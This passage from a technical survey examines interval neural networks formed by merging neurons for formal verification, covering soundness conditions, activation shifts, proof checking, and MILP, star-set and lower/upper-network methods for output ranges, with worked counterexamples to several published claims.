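Sotoudeh and Thakur prove a general theorem for each failure. If an activation function σ takes both negative and positive values, there is a network that uses it and a partition for which the merged network misses an output of the original. To prove this, they generalise the Leaky ReLU example. They choose x and y with σ(x) < 0 < σ(y), use them as the weights into two hidden neurons, and connect each hidden neuron to its own output with weight 1. On input 1, the original network's two outputs have opposite signs. The merged neuron's outgoing weights both lie in [0, 2], so the merged network cannot produce outputs with opposite signs.

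If an activation function σ lacks the weakened intermediate value property, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ for which no b between a₁ and aₙ satisfies n · σ(b) = σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ). A counterexample network uses these numbers as the weights into n hidden neurons and adds the neurons' values to get its output. At the input 1, it outputs σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ). The merged network can only output n · σ(b) for some b between a₁ and aₙ, so it never produces that sum.

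These theorems guarantee only that some network fails. A Leaky ReLU network whose merged neurons are positive on all relevant inputs, for example, does not fail. The theorems also assume weight sets at least as precise as intervals, so octagons and polyhedra cannot help, but coarser sets might. In the Leaky ReLU example, widening all three outgoing intervals to [−0.5, 2] would let a merged value of 1 produce the correct outputs at the input 1. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur give no rule for how far to widen the intervals.

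The soundness theorem requires functions that are never negative, and the counterexample uses a function that takes both signs, so neither covers functions that are never positive. The averaging lemma works for these too, because dividing a negative value by a negative total still gives a non-negative share. The lemma requires only that the values in a group never have opposite signs.

### Shifting the activations

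Leaky ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1, violate the sign condition because they can be negative. Sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1, satisfies both conditions. For functions that can be negative, Sotoudeh and Thakur propose changing the network before merging its neurons.

Suppose that no activation falls below some negative number C on the inputs of interest. The modified network uses the activation function

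σ′(x) = max(σ(x) + |C|, 0),

which adds |C| to every hidden value, and the next layer subtracts the effect of this addition from its weighted sums. The subtraction needs a constant term, which costs at most one extra neuron per layer. On the inputs of interest, the modified network computes the same function as the original, and its hidden values are never negative.

In the Leaky ReLU example with inputs from −1 to 1, the hidden values are at least −0.5, so C = −0.5 works. For input 1, the hidden values change from 1 and −0.5 to 1.5 and 0. Subtracting 1, 0.5 and 0.5 from the three outputs, respectively, again gives 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

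Merging now works. The mean of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75, which the merged neuron reaches with an incoming weight of 0.25 (0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75). With outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 and the same subtractions, the outputs are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The repaired abstraction is valid only for the chosen inputs. At the input 2, the second hidden neuron has the original value −1, so the shifted value would be −0.5, but the maximum in σ′ replaces it with 0. The modified network then outputs 1.5, 2, −0.5 instead of 1, 2, −1. An ordinary INN of a ReLU network doesn't have this limit, and neither does the repair for tanh, since C = −1 works for every input.

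Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the lower bound C need not be tight, so a quick calculation is enough to find one. A loose bound keeps the abstraction sound but makes it less precise. For example, the true second output at the input 1 is 1. With C = −0.5, the merged network's second output can be anything from −0.5 to 2.5. With C = −10, the merged value lies between 9.5 and 11 and is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 2. The output then subtracts 10, so it can be anything from −10 to 12.

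### Filling the gaps in discontinuous functions

A shift does not help with the threshold function because it is already non-negative. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead let the activation function return a set of values at the jump. Their modified threshold function returns x above 1, 0 below 1, and any number from 0 to 1 at exactly 1. With an incoming weight of 1, the merged neuron can then have the value ½, and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 give the correct outputs 1, 1 and 0. Any solver for the INN must then handle the choice of value at the jump as well as the choice of weights.

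Neither repair covers functions that combine several neurons, such as max pooling, which returns the largest of a group of values. The framework assumes that each neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum.

### A broader claim that does not hold

Three years after Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper, Lal and Prabhakar claimed that their version of the abstraction is sound for any continuous activation function, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. They state two theorems to this effect but give no proofs, and neither theorem includes the sign condition.

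The claim is false for Leaky ReLU, because the Leaky ReLU example satisfies all their assumptions but their abstraction can't reproduce its outputs. In their version, the merged neuron has a count of 2, and its outgoing weights are the unscaled hulls [1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. If h is the merged value, the first output is 2h and the third is 2h multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. For the first output to be 0.5, h must be 0.25, but then the third output is between 0 and 0.5 and can't be −0.5.

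It is also false for tanh. At input 1, the hidden values are about 0.76 and −0.76, so the outputs are 0, 0.76 and −0.76. The merged network's first output is 0 only if h is 0, but then its other two outputs are also 0.

The claim holds for ReLU and sigmoid because they are continuous and never negative. Lal and Prabhakar mention signs later in the paper, where their method for computing the reachable set requires all inputs to a neuron to have the same sign. They note that ReLU guarantees this after the first layer. They also describe the networks in their experiments as ReLU networks, so the counterexamples don't affect those results. But anyone who relied on the theorem to abstract a tanh controller could certify an unsafe system, unless they shifted the activations first.

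### Proofs that a computer can check

A correct theorem does not rule out mistakes in the program that merges the neurons or in the verifier that analyses the result. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers are complex tools whose bugs can make their results wrong. They describe a remedy in which the verifier outputs a proof that a separate, reliable program can check.

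Only a result that no violation exists needs such a proof. If a verifier finds a violation, running the original network on that input is enough to confirm it. Confirming that there are no violations is much harder, and the proof may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce proofs for merged networks. Each proof has two independent parts. One shows that the small network is safe, and the other shows that the original is safe if the small one is. Existing tools can produce the first part, but the second is new. Elboher and colleagues expect the combined proof to be shorter than a direct one, because the small network has fewer neurons.

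The method covers a kind of merging, used by the verification toolbox CORA, that puts intervals only on the biases. It does not cover INNs with interval weights. CORA first bounds each neuron's value on the given input set by interval arithmetic. It then removes a group of neurons with similar bounds, multiplies their bounds by their outgoing weights and adds the resulting interval to the biases of the next layer.

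This merging handles negative values because it bounds the removed neurons' contribution instead of averaging the neurons. In the Leaky ReLU example with inputs from −1 to 1, both hidden values lie in [−0.5, 1]. Removing both neurons gives the output intervals [−1, 2], [−0.5, 1] and [−0.5, 1], which contain 0.5, 1 and −0.5 respectively. But the outputs no longer depend on the input, and the abstraction is valid only for the input set that produced the bounds.

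The proof of over-approximation proceeds layer by layer. The first rule turns the original network into a trivial abstract network where every added interval is [0, 0]. Each further rule covers the merging in one layer. It requires that the remaining weights and biases match the originals and that the new interval equal the removed neurons' bounds multiplied by their weights. The checker receives the original network, the input set, the unsafe outputs and the final abstract network, and reconstructs the steps in between.

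Elboher and colleagues use the verifier Marabou for the first part of the proof. Marabou can output proofs but takes each bias as a single number, so they replace the equation for each neuron with two inequalities, one for each end of its bias interval. Alternatively, they add an input variable that can take any value in the interval and connect it directly to the neuron.

The paper's worked example contains a mistake in this translation. The example merges three of its five hidden neurons, which have values of 0, 0 and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute −5 · [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45], which should become the output neuron's bias. The inequalities for Marabou instead use [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gives elsewhere as the bounds on the output.

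The wrong interval would make the abstraction unsound. When all inputs are 1, the original network outputs 0.2. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the other two must contribute between 0.65 and 0.75. With the wrong interval, the bias that replaces the removed neurons is at least −0.05, so the abstract network's output is at least 0.6, which excludes the true value of 0.2. A checker would catch this error only if it also compared Marabou's query with the abstract network.

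Even with a correct translation, one must still trust the pen-and-paper proof behind the layer-by-layer rules. The rules also depend on bounds for the removed neurons, which the printed rules take as given, so a checker would have to recompute them. The checker must also be correct. Elboher and colleagues suggest writing it with arbitrarily precise arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, even though it will be slower.

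Other researchers have made more progress on the part of the proof about a single network. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote Marabou's proof checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proved the new checker correct. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a checker in the theorem prover Lean that recomputes the bounds for each node of a network and compares them with the bounds it receives. Users then have to trust only the formal definition of the network and a small checking program.

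For merged networks, the second part of the proof still exists only as a design. The 2025 paper presents work in progress and leaves implementation and evaluation for later. The peer-reviewed version, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2026), still calls the work preliminary, and no implementation appears to have followed.

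The design accepts any abstraction method that comes with its own proof rule, so it could extend to INNs. The rule for an INN might be simpler than CORA's. A checker would go through the original weights and biases once and confirm that each interval in the INN contains the interval given by the merging rule. It would not need an input set or bounds on the neurons' values, but it would have to confirm that the merged layers use a continuous activation function whose outputs never include both positive and negative values.

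## Computing the output range of an interval network

Proving safety requires the output range of the merged network, which verifiers for ordinary networks can't compute directly. An ordinary network's weights are known numbers, so a weighted sum such as 3v₁ − 2v₂ is linear in the unknown values v₁ and v₂. In an INN, each weight is also unknown within its interval, so the sum contains products of two unknowns, w · v. Most verifiers rely on linear constraints, which can't express such a product.

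*Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023), which presents Sphynx, a verifier for interval-weight networks, discusses two obvious workarounds. One is to pass the products to the solver as quadratic constraints, which makes the problem much harder to solve. The other is to replace each product with a new variable that can take any value in the product of the two intervals. This keeps the constraints linear but loses the relation between the product and v. For example, if w and v both lie in [0, 1], the new variable can be 1 even when v is 0.

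Three published methods avoid the product in other ways. Each is claimed to be exact, but the claim fails on a small example, with consequences that differ between the methods.

### The MILP encoding

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's 2019 method uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Verifiers already use MILP for ordinary ReLU networks. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gives the usual encoding of a single neuron. Let z be its weighted sum, y its output, and L and U bounds on z with L < 0 < U. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active:

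y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ U · a, y ≤ z − L · (1 − a).

If a = 1, the first and last constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the second and third force y = 0.

In an INN, z can take a range of values. If none of the incoming values is negative, z is lowest when every weight and the bias are at their lower ends, and highest when they are all at their upper ends. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore drop the weight variables and use only the ends of the intervals. For incoming values v(s) and an output v′(t), their four constraints are

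Σₛ Wˡ(s,t) · v(s) + bˡ(t) ≤ v′(t),

0 ≤ v′(t),

v′(t) ≤ Σₛ Wᵘ(s,t) · v(s) + bᵘ(t) + M · q(t),

v′(t) ≤ M · (1 − q(t)).

Here q(t) is 0 or 1, and M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of any weighted sum in the network. These are the ordinary constraints with q in place of 1 − a. The lowest possible sum replaces z where z bounds the output from below, and the highest possible sum replaces z where z bounds the output from above.

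If q = 0, the output can be any non-negative number between the lowest and highest sums. If q = 1, the output must be 0, and the first constraint allows this only if the lowest sum is not positive.

The INN from the first section has a weight of [−1, 1] into its hidden neuron and a weight of 2 out of it. For an input of 1, the hidden value h must satisfy −1 ≤ h, 0 ≤ h and, with q = 0, h ≤ 1. Maximising the output, 2h, gives 2 and minimising it gives 0, which is the correct range.

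A full analysis solves two such problems for each output neuron, so an ACAS Xu network with five outputs needs ten. The input set can be any set described by linear constraints. The solving time depends mainly on the number of 0-or-1 variables. The encoding has one for each neuron, so merging neurons reduces this number. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* notes that with hundreds of neurons that can be either active or inactive, the bounds are generally inaccurate even with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver.

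Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the constraints have a solution exactly when the INN can map the values v to v′. This equivalence holds if no incoming value is negative. As the weights and bias move gradually from their lower to their upper ends, the weighted sum passes through every value in between, so the INN can produce every output that the constraints allow. The MILP then gives the INN's exact output range, and any excess over the original network's range comes from the merging.

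### Negative inputs

The theorem doesn't state this condition, but its proof relies on it implicitly. ReLU ensures that the condition holds for every layer after the first, so it can fail only for the network's inputs.

Suppose the input is −1 and the weight into a ReLU neuron is [−1, 1]. The weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron's true range is [0, 1]. In the encoding, the lower weight gives (−1) · (−1) = 1 and the upper weight gives 1 · (−1) = −1. The first constraint requires an output of at least 1. The third requires an output of at most −1 if q = 0, and the fourth requires at most 0 if q = 1. No output satisfies these constraints, so the MILP has no solution.

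A verifier that adds the unsafe region to the constraints would find no solution and declare the network safe, whatever the region is. The error is harder to notice when the input set also contains positive numbers, because the solver then ignores only the negative ones. For inputs from −1 to ¼, the encoding of the INN above gives the output range [0, ½], but the |x| network, which this INN is supposed to cover, outputs 1 at x = −1.

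The shape of the product p = w · v explains the condition. If w can be anything in [−1, 1], the possible pairs (v, p) fill two triangles that meet at the origin, like a bow tie. The right half, where v ≥ 0, is a single triangle, which the linear constraints −v ≤ p ≤ v describe exactly. The whole bow tie is not convex, so linear constraints can only approximate it unless we add a 0-or-1 variable.

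The simplest repair is to shift the inputs before merging, much as Sotoudeh and Thakur shift negative activations. If every input is at least −k, let x′ = x + k, which is never negative. Each neuron in the first hidden layer then needs a new bias, because

Σ w · x + b = Σ w · x′ + (b − k · Σ w).

Merging the rewritten network gives an INN that the MILP encoding handles correctly.

The shift makes the output range less precise. For the |x| network with inputs from −1 to 1, k = 1, and the hidden neurons have the weighted sums x′ − 1 and −x′ + 1. Merging them gives the weight [−1, 1] and the bias [−1, 1]. At x = −1, where x′ = 0, the merged neuron's range is [0, 1], as it should be. At x = 1, where x′ = 2, its weighted sum can be anything from −3 to 3, so the output can reach 6. Without the shift it could reach only 2. The range grows because the new bias depends on the weight, but the two vary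 independently in the INN.

Shifting after merging would also be sound but can give looser bounds. Suppose two hidden neurons compute the weighted sums x₁ and x₂, where both inputs are at least −1. Shifting first gives both neurons a bias of −1, so the merged bias is also −1. Merging first gives each input the weight [0, 1], so the bias correction becomes −([0, 1] + [0, 1]) = [−2, 0].

Sphynx's designers do state the non-negativity condition, and their repair looks different from shifting after merging but is algebraically the same. If a value can be as low as −k, they lower the lower bound and raise the upper bound, each by k times the width of the weight interval. For the weight [−1, 1] and k = 1, this gives the exact range [−1, 1] at the input −1, and [−3, 3] at the input 1. The repair also works for hidden layers whose activation function can output negative values, such as Leaky ReLU.

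We can fix this exactly by splitting the input set into regions where no input changes sign and swapping the two ends of the weight interval for negative inputs. At the input −1, the lower constraint then uses the weight 1 and the upper constraint uses −1, which gives the correct range [0, 1]. With n inputs there can be up to 2ⁿ regions, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu.

Splitting the weight interval helps less than splitting the value interval. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) bounds products of this kind and finds that splitting the weights at zero gives a limited improvement. For a weight and a value that both lie in [−1, 1], the smallest convex region around the bow tie is a full square, which allows any product from −1 to 1 at v = 0. Splitting the weight into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] narrows this range to between −½ and ½. Splitting the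 value at zero gives the true product, 0.

### Choosing the constant M

If M is too small, the fourth constraint cuts off outputs that the INN can produce. With M = 1, for instance, the encoding would give the INN above an output range of [0, 1] instead of [0, 2] at the input 1.

If M is too large, the solver runs into rounding problems. Solvers accept a 0-or-1 variable that is slightly off. If q is 0.000001 instead of 0 and M is 10⁹, the third constraint is off by 1,000. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal suggest estimating M from the overall size of each layer's weights. This estimate grows with every layer. With 50 neurons per layer and weights of up to 1 in absolute value, each layer can multiply the estimate by 50, so it can reach about 10³⁴ after 20 layers.

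A newer solver, described in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), keeps the weighted sum as a separate variable between its lowest and highest values. Its ReLU constraints use separate bounds on this sum for each neuron instead of a single large constant. If these bounds show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, it needs no 0-or-1 variable. The solver also requires all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem with negative inputs.

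For some neurons, they replace the exact ReLU with three linear constraints, which allow every point in the smallest triangle around its graph. This removes another 0-or-1 variable but is less precise. For example, if the weighted sum lies in [−1, 1], the triangle allows an output of up to ½ when the sum is 0. In their worked example, treating both hidden neurons of the interval network this way raises the computed bound from 0.21 to 0.24, but treating only one leaves it at 0.21.

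Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen take 4.8 hours on average to compute their bounds, on fully connected networks with at most 200 hidden neurons and on small convolutional ones. Their problem is harder than finding an output range because they compare an ordinary network with interval networks over all possible inputs, solving many MILPs. Their interval networks have as many neurons as the original. The same is true of those in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which adapts the 2019 encoding.

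### Interval stars

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar avoid MILP by pushing a set of values through the INN layer by layer. Their method extends star sets, which several verifiers use for ordinary networks. A star consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It represents all the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. The inputs from −1 to 1 form a star with centre −1, a single basis vector 1 and 0 ≤ α ≤ 2.

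Stars suit neural networks because both steps of a layer are simple. Computing the weighted sums only requires multiplying the centre and the basis vectors by the weights and adding the biases to the centre. The ReLU requires cutting the set where a neuron's weighted sum is 0, which adds one linear constraint on the coefficients. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives the formula for this cut, which is exact for ordinary stars.

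In an interval star, the entries of the centre and the basis vectors are intervals, and the coefficients can't be negative. To turn an input set into an interval star, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar draw a box around it and use the box's lowest corner as the centre. The coefficients then measure the distance from that corner, so the inputs can still be negative.

The algorithm computes the weighted sums with interval arithmetic. If W and b are the interval weights and biases, the centre becomes Wc + b, each basis vector v becomes Wv, and the constraints stay the same. The algorithm then applies the ReLU to one neuron at a time. It splits the star into a part where the neuron's weighted sum is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0, and uses a linear program to check whether either part is empty. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the neuron to 0 in the second. Each neuron can double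 the number of stars, so the worst case for N neurons is 2ᴺ linear programs. Each program has one constraint per neuron, plus those that describe the inputs and the safety requirement.

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar acknowledge that the first step only gives a superset. The same weights should multiply the centre and the basis vectors, but interval arithmetic allows different weights for each. In the INN with the weight [−1, 1] and inputs from −1 to 1, the weighted sum has the centre [−1, 1] and the basis vector [−1, 1]. The input 1 corresponds to α = 2, so the star allows any sum from −3 to 3 at that input instead of −1 to 1. The shifted MILP encoding has the same loss of precision.

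However, the cut isn't exact for interval stars, although they claim it is. For example, the star with centre [−1, 1] and no basis vectors represents the numbers from −1 to 1. Cutting it at x ≥ 0 should leave [0, 1], but the cut only constrains the coefficients, requiring that some choice of values from the intervals satisfies x ≥ 0. The value 1 does, so the star remains [−1, 1].

The proof wrongly allows one choice of centre and basis vectors for the point and another for the constraint. An ordinary star has only one choice, so the formula is exact in that case.

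The result of the cut always contains the true intersection, so the method is still sound. But negative values can remain after a ReLU and make later layers less precise. Suppose the hidden neuron h = ReLU([−1, 1] · x) feeds into the output 1 − h. At the input x = 1, h lies in [0, 1], so the output does too. The interval star keeps [−1, 1] for h and gives the output range [0, 2]. Plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range here because it applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

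### Timings for stars and MILP

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar compared the running times of their method and the MILP encoding on two kinds of INN. The first kind had two inputs, two outputs, and random weights and biases between −1 and 1. They made the second kind by perturbing every weight and bias in three ACAS Xu networks by 0.00001.

| INN | Stars at the end | Time with interval stars | Time with MILP |
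|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15 layers of 15 neurons | not given | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Random, 20 layers of 20 neurons | not given | 2.3 s | "model unbounded" |
| Random, 20 layers of 50 neurons | not given | 10.0 s | "model unbounded" |
| ACAS Xu 2_9 | 36 | 36 s | 321 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_7 | 151 | 114 s | 584 s |
| ACAS Xu 5_7 | 378 | 92 s | 595 s |

Interval stars were five to nine times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks but slower on the smallest random network. On the two larger random networks, the MILP solver reported that the output was unbounded. This is impossible for a network with bounded inputs and weights, and Bondalakunta and Prabhakar attribute the error to the large constants in the encoding. Separate bounds for each neuron might have prevented it.

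None of these INNs came from merging neurons. The perturbed networks still have all 300 hidden neurons, and their intervals are extremely narrow. Narrow intervals suit interval stars because both sources of imprecision disappear as the intervals shrink to single numbers. They also leave most neurons clearly active or clearly inactive, which keeps the number of stars small. Merging can produce weight intervals as wide as [−1, 1], which would probably cause many more neurons to split.

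The input set was also small, with the first input fixed at 0 and each of the others varying by at most 0.05. This probably helps explain why the MILP solver finished, since it never returned a result for an unmerged ACAS Xu network in Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's experiments. All inputs in both tests were non-negative, so the MILP encoding was valid.

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar compare only time and don't report the output ranges, so it is unclear how much precision the faster method lost. The MILP range is exact for these INNs if the solver handles the constants correctly, but the star range can be wider. On the INN of the |x| network with inputs from −1 to 1, interval stars give [−6, 6], while the true range is [0, 2].

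More recent work on stars with uncertain weights also focuses on small perturbations. *NNV3* (2026) describes a verification toolbox with an extension called ModelStar, which allows each weight to vary independently. The ModelStar test used a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. It perturbed one layer at a time, by between 0.05% and 0.4% of the layer's weight range, which is about the size of the rounding errors from storing weights with 7 to 10 bits. A merged INN, by contrast, usually has wide intervals in every layer.

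### A lower and an upper network

Lal and Prabhakar propose a reduction that would make special solvers unnecessary. They build two ordinary networks with the same shape as the INN. The lower network takes the lower end of every weight and bias interval, and the upper network takes the upper end. They run an ordinary star-based verifier on both. For inputs that can be negative, they split the input set by sign and swap the ends of the first layer's weights, as described above.

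According to the paper's theorem, for any non-negative input, the INN can produce an output exactly when each entry of that output lies between the corresponding entries of the lower and upper networks' outputs. This is correct for a network with a single layer of weights, but it fails as soon as there is a second layer with negative weights.

Consider an INN with one hidden neuron h = ReLU([0, 1] · x) and the output y = ReLU([−1, 1] · h + 1). At the input 1, h can be anything from 0 to 1, so y can be anything from 0 to 2. The lower network uses the weights 0 and −1, so it computes h = 0 and y = 1. The upper network uses the weights 1 and 1, so it computes h = 1 and y = 2. The method therefore gives the range [1, 2] and misses every output below 1.

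The lowest output, 0, requires the weight −1 and the highest hidden value, h = 1. The lower network always combines low weights with low hidden values, which gives the lowest sum only if the weights are not negative. The reported range is too small, so a verifier could "prove" that y never falls below 1 even though the INN, and possibly the original network, can output 0.

The next table compares the three methods on small INNs from this section.

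| INN and inputs | True range | MILP | Interval stars | Lower and upper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU([−1, 1] · x), x = −1 | [0, 1] | no solution | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 · ReLU([−1, 1] · x), x from −1 to 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−6, 6] | [0, 2] |
| 1 − ReLU([−1, 1] · x), x = 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | 1 and 0 |
| ReLU([−1, 1] · ReLU([0, 1] · x) + 1), x = 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [1, 2] |

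The MILP encoding leaves out negative inputs, so its result in the second row is correct only because the positive inputs happen to give the same range. In the third row, the "lower" network has the higher output because its hidden value is lower and the output subtracts that value.

Trained networks usually have negative weights, so the theorem rarely applies to them. The lower network gives a valid lower bound if no lower weight after the first layer is negative, and the upper network gives a valid upper bound if no upper weight after the first layer is negative. The lower bound is more likely to be invalid, because a merged interval covers the weights between two whole groups, so its lower end is usually negative and its upper end usually positive.

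One of Lal and Prabhakar's own results fits this pattern. In TORA, a benchmark in which a network controls an oscillating cart, the original network keeps one variable within [2.64, 2.84] after two steps. The range from the merged network starts at 6.0, so it doesn't contain that interval.

The upper bounds are safer but not guaranteed to hold. When neurons merge in pairs, each connection between two pairs covers four weights. If positive and negative weights were equally common and independent, all four would be negative in one case out of 16. In that case, the upper network could underestimate the highest output.

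The algorithm has a second flaw, which affects networks with several outputs even if no weight is negative. The theorem bounds each output separately, but the algorithm takes the convex hull of the two networks' reachable sets, which contains only weighted averages of their points. Suppose an INN has two outputs, each equal to w · x with its own weight w in [0, 1]. At the input 1, the lower network outputs (0, 0) and the upper network outputs (1, 1). The convex hull is the line segment between these points, where both outputs are equal. The INN can also output (1, 0), which is outside the hull, so the algorithm would miss an unsafe region where the first output is above 0.8 and the second is below 0.2.

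Connecting the two networks to each other solves both problems. Every neuron after the inputs gets a lower copy and an upper copy. The lower copy uses the lower weights and takes its input from the lower copy of each source neuron, or from the upper copy if the weight is negative. The upper copy uses the upper weights and takes its input from the upper copy of each source neuron, or from the lower copy if the weight is negative. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with twice as many neurons, so any ordinary verifier can analyse it. For non-negative inputs, every output of the INN lies between its two copies. The analysis must let each output vary separately between its copies instead of taking the convex hull. In the example with the missing outputs, the copies of h are 0 and 1, so the lower copy of y is ReLU(−1 · 1 + 1) = 0 and the upper copy is 2.

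The connected network is sound but can be less precise than the MILP. Suppose h ranges from 0 to 1, two neurons in the next layer both copy it, and the output is the ReLU of their difference. The true output is always 0, and the MILP encoding gives exactly 0 because it uses the same variable h for both neurons. The connected network bounds each neuron by [0, 1] but doesn't record that they are equal, so it gives the output range [0, 1].

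## Where precision is lost, by calculation

Even with an exact solver, an INN's output range can be much wider than the original network's. The small examples below show where the extra width comes from and when a simpler method gives a better answer. The derivations are original calculations unless a source is cited. Output neurons in the examples have no ReLU.

### What merging does to one group

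In the earlier example, two neurons with the values 1 and 3 feed a target neuron through the weights 7 and 10, so they contribute 7 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 37. Merging them gives a connection with the weight [14, 20]. If the merged neuron has the average value, 2, its contribution can be anything from 28 to 40, because the hull keeps the smallest and largest weights but not which neuron each belonged to. The width of this interval is the difference between the largest and smallest original weights times the sum of the group's values, here (10 − 7) · (1 + 3) = 12.

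The merged neuron can also take any value from 1 to 3, which widens the contribution to [14, 60]. Two neurons would contribute the upper end, 60, if both had the value 3 and the weight 10. Multiplying by the group size in effect counts the most active neuron once for every member of the group.

This can lose a lot of precision in ReLU layers, where many neurons are often 0. Suppose one neuron in a group of 50 has the value 1, the others are 0, and all outgoing weights are 1. The group contributes 1, but the merged neuron can have the value 1, and its outgoing weight is 50, so it can contribute 50. Lal and Prabhakar store the group size separately from the weight, but their networks still multiply by it, so they lose the same amount of precision.

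An INN also loses precision because each of its weights can vary independently within its interval. Suppose two neurons both equal the input x, which lies in [0, 1]. Two neurons in the next layer each copy the second neuron, and the output subtracts one copy from the other, so it is always 0. Merging the first two neurons gives the merged neuron the correct value, x, but its weight to each copy becomes 2 · [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The weight can be 2 for one copy and 0 for the other, so the INN's output range is [−2, 2]. A better solver would not narrow this range, because the INN can produce these outputs.

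### An example where merging makes the range worse

The network from the earlier sections has three outputs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], the true range of each is [0, 1].

Interval bound propagation on the original network gives the ranges [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. Only the first is too wide, for the same reason as in the |x| network.

Merging the hidden neurons gives one neuron with values in [0, 1] and outgoing weights 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2]. All three outputs therefore range over [0, 2], even with an exact solver. The second and third outputs each depend on only one original neuron, but the INN can count that neuron twice.

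### Why interval arithmetic on an INN never helps

Interval bound propagation is quick and works with interval weights, but running it on the INN never gives a narrower range than running it on the original network.

To prove this, let I(s) be the interval that interval bound propagation computes for a neuron s of the original network, and let J(A) be the interval it computes for a merged neuron A of the INN. We claim that J(A) contains I(s) for every neuron s in the group A.

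The claim holds for the inputs, which stay unmerged and have the same intervals in both networks. Now suppose it holds for one layer, and let t be a neuron in a group B of the next layer. In the original network, the neurons in A contribute the sum of the intervals W(s,t) · I(s). Each of these products lies within

[min W, max W] · J(A),

where the minimum and maximum cover all the weights from A to B. This is because widening a factor can only widen a product of intervals. There are |A| such products, so their sum lies within

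|A| · [min W, max W] · J(A).

That is exactly what the merged neuron A contributes to B. The bias interval of B contains the bias of t, and summing the contributions and bias, then applying the ReLU, preserves the containment. J(B) therefore contains I(t), and the claim follows for every layer. Output neurons are not merged, so each output's interval from the INN contains its interval from the original network.

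The proof doesn't use the averaging lemma or assume anything about signs, so it also works for Leaky ReLU and tanh, for which merging is unsound in general. Interval arithmetic on those merged networks gives valid bounds for the original network, even though an exact analysis of them may not. However, interval bound propagation on the original gives bounds that are at least as tight.

An interval pass through the original network also takes little compute. Building the INN takes about as much work, because the merging rule reads every weight of the original. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary pass through an ACAS Xu network and about 0.8 milliseconds for a pass through an INN made from it. They caution that the timings were noisy and that they had not optimised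 their code for this step. Even so, a smaller network could save only fractions of a millisecond, which is of little use.

An INN can therefore improve on interval bound propagation only if the analysis tracks relations between neurons, as the MILP encoding does.

### An example where the INN wins

Suppose a network has one input x in [0, 1] and three hidden neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = x and h₃ = 2x. Its output is

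y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃,

which is always 0. Interval bound propagation gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2], because it treats the three neurons as unrelated.

Merging h₁ and h₂ gives a neuron h = x with outgoing weight 2. The MILP encoding keeps h and h₃ as variables that both depend on x, so it gives y = 2x − 2x = 0. This result is exact, and the network has one fewer neuron.

The merge loses no precision here because h₁ and h₂ are identical, but it can still give tighter bounds than interval bound propagation on the original network when they differ. If h₂ = 1.1x and h₃ = 2.1x, the original network's output is still 0. The merged neuron has the incoming weight [1, 1.1], so y = 2 · [1, 1.1] · x − 2.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval bound propagation on the original network gives [−2.1, 2.1].

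Merging all three neurons of the first version instead gives an incoming weight of [1, 2] and an outgoing weight of 3 · [−1, 1] = [−3, 3]. The output range is then [−6, 6], three times as wide as the range from interval bound propagation.

CORA's merging with interval biases, which Elboher and colleagues describe, multiplies each removed neuron's bounds by that neuron's own weight, so it needs no hull or group-size factor. It loses precision instead because the removed neurons no longer depend on the input. The table compares the methods on both examples, with h₁ and h₂ merged or removed in the second.

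| Method | Three-output network, x in [−1, 1] | h₁ + h₂ − h₃, x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1], [0, 1], [0, 1] | 0 |
| Interval bound propagation on the original | [0, 2], [0, 1], [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| INN, interval arithmetic | [0, 2], [0, 2], [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| INN, exact solver | [0, 2], [0, 2], [0, 2] | 0 |
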